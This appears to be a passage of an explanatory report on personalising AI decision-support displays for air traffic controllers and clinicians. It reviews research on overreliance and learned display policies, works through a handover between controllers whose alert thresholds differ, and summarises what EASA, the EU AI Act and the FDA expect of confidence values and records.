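In MAHALO, a European research project, an AI tool advised controllers on resolving conflicts between aircraft. Controllers responded better to advice that matched the separation they preferred to keep. Transparency, meaning how much the display revealed about the tool's reasoning, had no main effect. A model of the user may therefore help more by changing the advice than by changing the explanation. A go-around prediction can't be adapted to the controller in the same way, because the controller's preferences don't affect how likely the pilot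 is to break off the landing.

Personality traits are only weakly linked to how well people understand an AI, but they might still help identify who needs encouragement to read an explanation. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, tested this with a tutoring program that gives students hints on logic problems. Earlier research with the program found that students low in conscientiousness learned more when the hints were explained, while the most conscientious learned more without explanations. Students low in need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, tended to ignore the explanations.

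Bahel and colleagues recruited students who scored low on both traits. The control group had to click a button to see why they had received a hint. For the other group, the first page of the explanation opened automatically, and students who tried to close it within 27 seconds saw a message encouraging them to stay.

With the automatic version, students looked at explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds in the control group. They also achieved 70% of the possible improvement between a test before the session and one after it, compared with 20% in the control group. The automatic opening probably caused most of these differences, since seven of the ten students who received the message dismissed it.

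This is a very large gain for a small change to the screen, but the analysis included only 36 students, so the experiment needs repeating. It also doesn't show that the display had to match the traits. Every student had the same low scores, so the automatic version might have helped other students too. To test the matching, researchers would have to give both versions to students with high scores as well. The traits were measured with questionnaires, which an employer might find awkward to give to nurses or controllers.

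Behaviour can be a more direct guide. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, returned to the puzzles about medicines for sick aliens and added "probe questions", for which they had the AI recommend a wrong answer. After two well-chosen probes, they could predict with over 90% accuracy whether a participant would be in the half that over-relied more on later puzzles.

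They then adapted the help to each group. People who over-relied on the AI did not see its recommendation when the AI was uncertain. The others could still see it, because they tended to check it and could use it to reach the right answer quickly. The personalised help made the over-reliant group more accurate than standard help did, while the other group did about equally well with every kind of help.

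A hospital could not show staff a deliberately wrong recommendation about a real patient, but it could do so in a simulator. Swaroop and colleagues expect over-reliance to vary with the task, and perhaps from day to day, so the results might not carry over to the ward.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes assistance that adapts to changes in a user's trust during a session. It offers explanations when trust is low and forces pauses to counter over-reliance. This improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Participants worked with AIs that were right 71% or 64% of the time, so they had many errors to catch. The improvement would be smaller with a more accurate tool, and a forced pause could use up much of the time a tower controller has to make a decision.

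### How a program learns which display to use

A learned policy is a rule that a program derives from the results of past decisions. For a confidence display, the program could work as follows:

1. It records the state, which consists of the user, the kind of case and the time available.
2. It chooses an action: no advice, advice alone, advice with a confidence value, or advice with the value on request.
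3. The user decides. Once the right answer is available, the program calculates a reward.
4. It uses the reward to update its estimate of how well that action works in that state.
5. For the next case, it usually chooses the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another.

The reward could be

r = c − w × t,

where c is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, t is the time taken in seconds, and w is the cost of a second. If w is 0.01, an extra second costs as much as one percentage point of accuracy. The reward could also include what people like, and researchers have adapted a driving agent's explanations to both preference and performance.

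The update in step 4 is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (r − old estimate),

where α sets how far one result moves the estimate. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest reward.

Step 5 has to balance exploring with using what the program has learned. If the program always chose the display with the highest estimate, a bad result on the first try could rule out a good display forever. To avoid this, it can pick a display at random for, say, one case in ten, or add a bonus to the estimates of displays it has rarely tried.

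### An example with two users

Suppose nurses A and B are equally accurate without advice, but A reads percentages faster than B. The numbers are invented, and w is 0.01.

| Display | A: accuracy and time | A: average reward | B: accuracy and time | B: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 70%, 10 s | 0.60 | 70%, 10 s | 0.60 |
| Advice alone | 80%, 8 s | 0.72 | 80%, 8 s | 0.72 |
| Advice with confidence | 86%, 10 s | 0.76 | 82%, 16 s | 0.66 |
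| Confidence on request | 84%, 11 s | 0.73 | 81%, 10 s | 0.71 |

With enough data, the program would show A the confidence value and give B the advice alone, although B is slightly more accurate with the value. The choice depends on w, which sets how many points of accuracy a second is worth. The confidence value gives A 6 more points of accuracy but takes 2 extra seconds, so A should see it if a second is worth less than 3 points. B gains 2 points but takes 8 extra seconds, so a second has to be worth less than a quarter of a point. Both nurses should therefore see the confidence value on a quiet shift, when a second is worth almost nothing, but neither should in an emergency, when a second is worth 4 points.

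The program starts without this table, so it has to estimate the rewards from single decisions, whose outcomes vary widely. Suppose it correctly estimates the reward for showing B the confidence value at 0.66. If B then takes 16 seconds and gets a case wrong, the reward is −0.16 and the estimate falls to 0.58. That drop of 0.08 is larger than the 0.06 difference in reward between this display and plain advice.

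### Learning about one person at a time

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes Modiste, a program that learns a separate policy for each new user. It starts with an estimated 50% chance of error for every kind of help. The more successful version then updates each estimate by averaging the user's errors on the most similar past cases answered with that kind of help. An exploration bonus makes the program more likely to try kinds of help it has seldom used.

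In one test, 30 people identified animals in 100 images, either alone or with help from an AI's prediction or other people's opinions. The researchers had distorted some of the images so that different help suited different animals. People made significantly fewer errors with this version of Modiste than with any fixed kind of help. They also made fewer errors than with a policy based on a majority vote among the policies learned for ten earlier users.

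The other test was less favourable to Modiste. Fifty people answered 60 questions on four subjects, either alone or with answers from a language model. Those who used Modiste did better than those who worked alone, but no better than those who always saw the model's answer. Most people generally did better with the model, so there was little to personalise. With today's much stronger models, there would probably be even less reason to hide the answer to such questions.

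Personalised help is most useful when the same person needs different help in different cases. In simulations of such people, the better version of Modiste came within 5 percentage points of the lowest possible error rate, while the majority policy came within 12. Personalising made no difference for simulated people who did equally well with any help.

The experiments with real users had only five people per method for the images and ten for the questions. Participants learned after every answer whether they and the advice had been right, which gave Modiste the immediate feedback it needs. Modiste chose between sources of advice, but did not choose whether to show a confidence value.

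### Learning from earlier records

Trying out displays on live cases is risky because some displays will be worse. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by learning from decisions that people have already made. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used it to choose what help to give people picking suitable exercises for fictional characters.

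The researchers first collected decisions from 142 people, varying the help largely at random. The four actions were no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and a recommendation on request. The state combined the user's need for cognition (low or high), the main issue in the case, whether the AI was right, the user's initial knowledge, and the user's performance so far on that issue. This made 64 states and 256 combinations of state and action. With 24 assisted decisions per person, each combination averaged only about 13 decisions.

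The method, called Q-learning, extends the update rule above by adding the value of the next state to the reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next state, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The researchers set γ to 0 to maximise immediate accuracy, which gives the simpler rule. They set it to 0.99 to maximise what people learned about exercise. In that case, they also credited each kind of help with the user's score on later questions answered without help.

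They then tested the policies on new participants. In the first experiment, with 316 people, the AI was right 71.4% of the time. Participants high in need for cognition were right 75% of the time with the accuracy policy, and 67% when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. Those low in need for cognition scored 70% and 65%. In the second experiment, with 964 people, the accuracy policy also beat random help and explanations alone. The learning policy taught people more than the accuracy policy did only in the first experiment, and only if they were low in need for cognition.

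These are the largest tests of a learned policy described so far, but the policy used information that no real tool has. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes the system as taking account of how confident the AI is, whereas in the experiments the researchers entered whether the AI was right. The policy could therefore hide recommendations exactly when they were wrong, which Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. With a real confidence value, the policy would sometimes hide good advice and show bad advice, so the gain would probably be smaller.

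The improvement in accuracy may also have had little to do with personality. The best actions for accuracy did not differ significantly between people low and high in need for cognition. For both groups, the policy tended to give a recommendation when the AI was right and withhold it when the AI was wrong. No participants received a policy based on the case alone, so the experiments can't show how much personalising added.

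When the recommendation was available on request, participants low in need for cognition opened it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. If operators behave the same way, a confidence value behind a button would mostly reach those who already like to think things through.

The experiments also don't test the most obvious alternative to hiding doubtful advice, showing it with a low confidence value. Hiding the advice stops people from following it, but also stops a knowledgeable operator from using the parts that are right. Researchers could compare the two by adding "advice with confidence" to the four actions and using the tool's real confidence value in the state.

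### Too few decisions and too little feedback

Even in the example of the two nurses, the program would need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference for A between plain advice and advice with a confidence value, it would need about 1,400 decisions with each. After 50 decisions with each, it would still pick the worse one about 30% of the time. These figures cover only one kind of case and one level of time pressure.

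Alerts are too rare for a system to learn what to show a single controller. At the first SafeOPS airport, with 17 alerts in 10,000 approaches, 2,800 alerts would take more than 1.6 million approaches. The system could learn faster by pooling data from everyone in the same job and then adjusting slowly to each person, but it would start from what suits the average user. Simulators could supply more go-arounds, though controllers may behave differently when they expect them.

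Rewards also depend on feedback, which may arrive late or never. A doctor who orders a biopsy gets the result days later, while one who sends the patient home may never learn that there was a tumour. If the program counts only cases with a known outcome, it might favour a display that leads doctors to miss cancers, because many of those mistakes are missing from the data.

Time is much easier to record than accuracy, so a program with poor feedback may mainly learn which display makes people decide fastest. Buçinca and colleagues point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2024), a later version of their paper, that designers can inspect an offline policy before anyone uses it. This would let them notice if the policy favoured speed, but offline learning can't supply outcomes that weren't recorded. It may also work poorly in situations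 that are rare in the records.

### A display that changes under the operator

Adapting a display can change the behaviour the adaptation relies on. In their earlier experiments with the alien puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues showed some people the AI's advice at the start of every puzzle and others a random mix of help. Without time pressure, when wrong advice appeared at the start, people in the mixed group relied on it more than those who always saw advice then. The researchers call this a scarcity effect. They found no significant scarcity effect under time pressure.

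A confidence value that appears only occasionally might influence people more than one that is always shown. If so, data collected while everyone always saw it would be a poor guide to what happens once the program starts hiding it. In the 2025 experiments, people also learned to use the AI differently depending on which help they saw first. The program would have to keep learning as its users adjusted to it, with even fewer decisions to learn from at each stage.

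Operators also have to keep track of changes on the screen. Several of the drone pilots did not return to the inspection view after a safety problem passed. Xu and colleagues suggest explaining why information appears or disappears, and letting pilots control the changes. This is easy with a rule such as "no percentages with more than six aircraft", but harder with a learned policy, which may treat two similar cases differently because of a small difference in its estimates.

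An employer could update a learned policy only between shifts and tell staff what had changed. The display would then stay predictable during a shift, and a few simple rules could still adjust it when traffic is heavy.

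## Who should decide what an operator sees?

Someone has to decide how far one operator's screen may differ from another's, whether operators change the display themselves or a program does it for them. Operators have a strong claim to make that decision because they answer for the outcome. But colleagues also look at the screen, take it over at the end of a shift, and, after an accident, sometimes have to work out what it showed.

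### The case for leaving it to the operator

It seems unfair to hold people responsible for decisions while someone else controls what they know. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as insisting that humans remain the only decision-makers and keep ultimate responsibility. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, asks what liability controllers will have when a machine recommends an action or even compels them to take it.

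By this argument, operators have a better claim to see a confidence value than to hide it. A controller who has to justify clearing a departure can reasonably demand to see the tool's estimate, such as a 70% chance of a go-around. The controller would find it harder to defend having switched that estimate off.

The other main reasons to let operators decide are acceptance and fit with their working style. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) recommends letting controllers decide what they see and when. It draws on ARTIMATION and on MAHALO, which ran two field studies with 36 controllers, and reports that controllers rejected some valid solutions only because they would have solved the problem differently.

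The recommendation to adapt applies only to aspects of a system in which a controller's preferences are consistent over time. Designers should assess the safety risk before adapting these aspects. They should also check the adapted system against performance targets, because a system that imitates an individual controller may work less well overall.

The evidence is weaker for displays than for advice, because MAHALO adapted only the advice to individual controllers. Cocchioni and colleagues believe that letting controllers change the tool's advice is worthwhile even if they sometimes replace the best solution with a worse one. That may be right when the result is a slightly longer route, but hiding a warning could do far more harm.

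### The case for a common display

People who work together need to know what their colleagues can see. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the example of two pilots who get weather information from different sources. The values and the confidence in them may differ, so both pilots should use the same source. A doctor and a nurse discussing a patient have a similar problem if only one of them sees that a risk score is very uncertain.

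Relief staff have less time to get used to local habits. An agency nurse who works on three wards may use three versions of the same tool in a week. Training also becomes harder as options are added, since four on/off settings make 16 possible displays.

Some differences between operators' displays are harmless. A colleague can recognise a warning in orange as easily as one in magenta. A personal alert threshold is riskier because it determines whether a warning appears at all.

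### A handover between two controllers

Suppose controller A's alert appears when the estimated chance of a go-around passes 50%, and controller B's when it passes 90%. B relieves A while an arriving aircraft is 6 nautical miles from the runway and the estimate is 70%. A's screen shows the alert, so A is holding a departing aircraft. A tells B that the departure is waiting but doesn't explain why, because the alert is on the screen. When B logs in, B's settings load and the alert disappears.

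| | On the screen | What the controller assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A, leaving | A go-around alert | B can see the alert and will keep holding the departure |
| B, taking over | No alert | A go-around is very unlikely, and whatever A was waiting for has passed |

At the first SafeOPS airport, where the tool also used a high threshold, an approach without an alert had a 0.20% chance of ending in a go-around. If B assumes this aircraft is typical of those approaches, B's estimate is 350 times too low. B has about 88 seconds before a controller would normally clear the departure, and nothing on the screen gives B a reason to wait.

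If A were relieving B, an alert would appear as A logged in. A could mistake a steady 70% for a sudden change and send the arriving aircraft around unnecessarily.

Both controllers have chosen reasonable settings. A fuller briefing would prevent the mistake, but A would have to remember at a busy moment that B's screen works differently. The system could instead keep A's settings until every aircraft already on approach has landed. Using a common threshold or showing both controllers the 70% would be simpler.

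### What Europe's aviation regulator expects

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines operational explainability as the need to give end users "understandable" information on how an AI-based system came to its results. A confidence value doesn't explain how a system reached a result, and EASA covers it in separate objectives.

The objectives apply to the "applicant", usually the company seeking approval for a system.

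| Subject | What EASA expects | What this means for a confidence value |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail (EXP-13) | The applicant sets it according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system | A busy controller could see a grade, and a planner the exact figure |
| Customisation (EXP-14) | Where a system offers customisation, users can change the level of detail | Applicants may offer this setting but don't have to |
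| Timing (EXP-15) | The applicant decides when explanations are available, considering time pressure, users' needs and the effect on operations | The figure could appear before, during or after a decision |
| Explanation on request (EXP-16) | Users can get an explanation, or more detail, when they need it | The figure could be behind a button |
| Stated uncertainty (EXP-04 and EXP-07) | The system can indicate its confidence in an output and monitor whether it stays within a specified level | The system has to produce a value, but includes it in explanations only "as needed" |

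EASA expects a confidence value to exist and allows companies to display it, but does not require it to be on screen all the time. It is firmer about warnings. Users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to act (EXP-19), and their training should cover what to do when monitoring detects a problem with the system's confidence (EXP-18).

These expectations also depend on what the tool does. EASA sees no need for new explanations to users when AI only adds to the information they have and doesn't change how they work. It does see a need once a tool helps people decide. A go-around tool that predicts an event but recommends nothing could arguably fall into either group.

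EASA suggests that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who don't may want more. This describes what users are likely to ask for, but a company that used it as a rule for what to show would give the least information to those who already trust the system too much.

EASA describes these objectives as a first set, not as definitive guidance. Formal rules are still in preparation. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA lists the rules on air traffic management and controllers' licences among those affected.

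EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to keep traceable records, that certified systems could not learn while in operation, and that updates would go through a controlled and documented process. If the rule against learning in operation covers display software, a program that learns what to show each controller could not adjust itself during a shift.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to more advanced automation, in which the user may be somewhere else or not present. EASA's summaries of the 2025 and 2026 proposals don't mention displaying a confidence value.

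### The EU AI Act and American guidance

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems in many sectors. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to make them transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

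Both articles permit a confidence value beside each output, but neither requires one. A provider might meet the duty on accuracy by giving overall figures in the manual. But if users couldn't interpret a tool's output without knowing its confidence, the provider would find it hard to argue that a manual was enough.

An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore use an older tool for years without its supplier having to meet Article 13, although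 special rules apply to systems for public authorities.

The Act applies to aviation by a different route. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems (EASA, 2026).

Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that deployers must ensure that the people overseeing high-risk systems are competent. If a hospital lets nurses change an alert threshold, competence should include knowing which patients will no longer trigger an alert.

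The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and publishes guidance that is not legally binding. In 2024, it issued transparency principles with the Canadian and British regulators for devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, manufacturers should tell users what a device is for, how well it performs, what its limitations are and, where possible, how it reaches its outputs.

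FDA draft guidance from January 2025 is more relevant to the handover problem. If users can change a device's operating point, such as the level at which an alert appears, the labelling should explain when each setting is appropriate and how to tell which one is in use. Neither document generally requires a confidence value for each output, though both permit one.

### A fixed minimum with optional detail

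The regulators leave room for a compromise in which everyone sees the same essential information and each operator can change only the additional detail. EASA comes close to this when it describes displays that adapt to the situation within limits the designer sets in advance.

For the go-around tool, the minimum could be an alert at one threshold for the whole tower, and a notice whenever the tool is off, is using old weather data or is outside the conditions it can handle. Controllers could then choose whether to show the percentage, the trend and the likely cause. A useful test is whether a relief controller who saw only the minimum could still make a safe decision. If not, some of the optional information belongs in the minimum.

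In a control tower, the employer should choose a common threshold, after consulting controllers and testing it, and should be accountable for that choice. A common threshold can't suit controllers who weigh false alarms and misses differently, but this matters less when passengers and crews suffer most of the harm from a miss. There is little reason for their protection to depend on which controller is on duty.

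Medicine is different because patients can reasonably disagree about how much risk justifies a biopsy. A doctor needs to consider the patient's view and can't do so if the hospital's alert hides the estimate. At a minimum, doctors should have easy access to the confidence value, even if it isn't on the first screen.

Operators could also be allowed to add warnings but not remove them. Controller A, for instance, could keep a discreet personal mark for estimates between 50% and 90%. But the mark would disappear when B took over, so the handover problem would return in a milder form. The mark should look different from the common alert, and the handover checklist should include it.

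Optional detail can't replace the minimum display at a handover. Venditti and colleagues intend the Alicante assistant's log partly for debriefing before the next shift. The log takes minutes to read, so controllers would still need the most urgent information on the main screen.

### Testing what operators may change

Before anyone sees the confidence values, an organisation should run the tool with its alerts hidden, so that controllers can't make an alert come true by reacting to it, and compare its predictions with what happens. A tower would need roughly 140 alerts marked 90% to confirm that such alerts are right between about 85% and 95% of the time. At 17 alerts per 10,000 approaches, collecting that many would take more than 80,000 approaches. The organisation would have to repeat the check after every significant update to the model.

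The next step is to test the settings, preferably in a simulator with planted errors. Suppose operators catch 70% of these errors with one setting and 80% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial needs about 290 planted errors for each setting. With 20 errors per session, testing three approved displays would take about 44 sessions. Testing all 16 combinations of four on-off settings would take about 235, and more if each person's decisions tend to be alike. Offering a few tested presets is therefore much more practical than letting operators combine options freely.

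The sessions should include handovers between people with different settings, because a display can pass every individual test and still fail at a handover. They also need good records. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes a simulation of high-altitude UK airspace that logs an AI agent's behaviour so people can review it, following EASA's guidance on what to record. A control tower or hospital would need similar logs from its own simulator, including the display settings.

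Average results can hide harm to a minority. Suppose 80% of a hospital's nurses are experienced and 20% are new, and both groups make 10 errors per 100 decisions. A new setting cuts this to 8 for experienced nurses but raises it to 15 for new ones. The overall rate falls from 10 to 9.4, so the setting looks like a success. The hospital should report each group's results separately and either improve the setting or withhold it from new nurses.

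Once the tool is in use, the log has to record what was on the screen as well as what the model calculated. If it contains only "70%", an investigator might conclude that controller B ignored a warning that B's settings had hidden. EASA expects companies to provide the means to record the system's inputs and outputs and its interactions with the user (EXP-09), and mentions images of the workstation as one possibility. A smaller record would list the settings, the software version, when each alert appeared and disappeared, and any detail the operator opened. Investigators could then recreate the screen if they still had that version of the software.

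Operators may object to a record of everything they open or hide. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that pilots' data needs protection from punitive use. EASA notes that official safety investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to establish individual responsibility, but an employer's own inquiry may have other aims. Staff who fear discipline might open every explanation just to have it on record, which would waste their time and make the log useless for finding out which details they need. Employers and staff should agree on who can read the log, and for what purpose, before recording starts.
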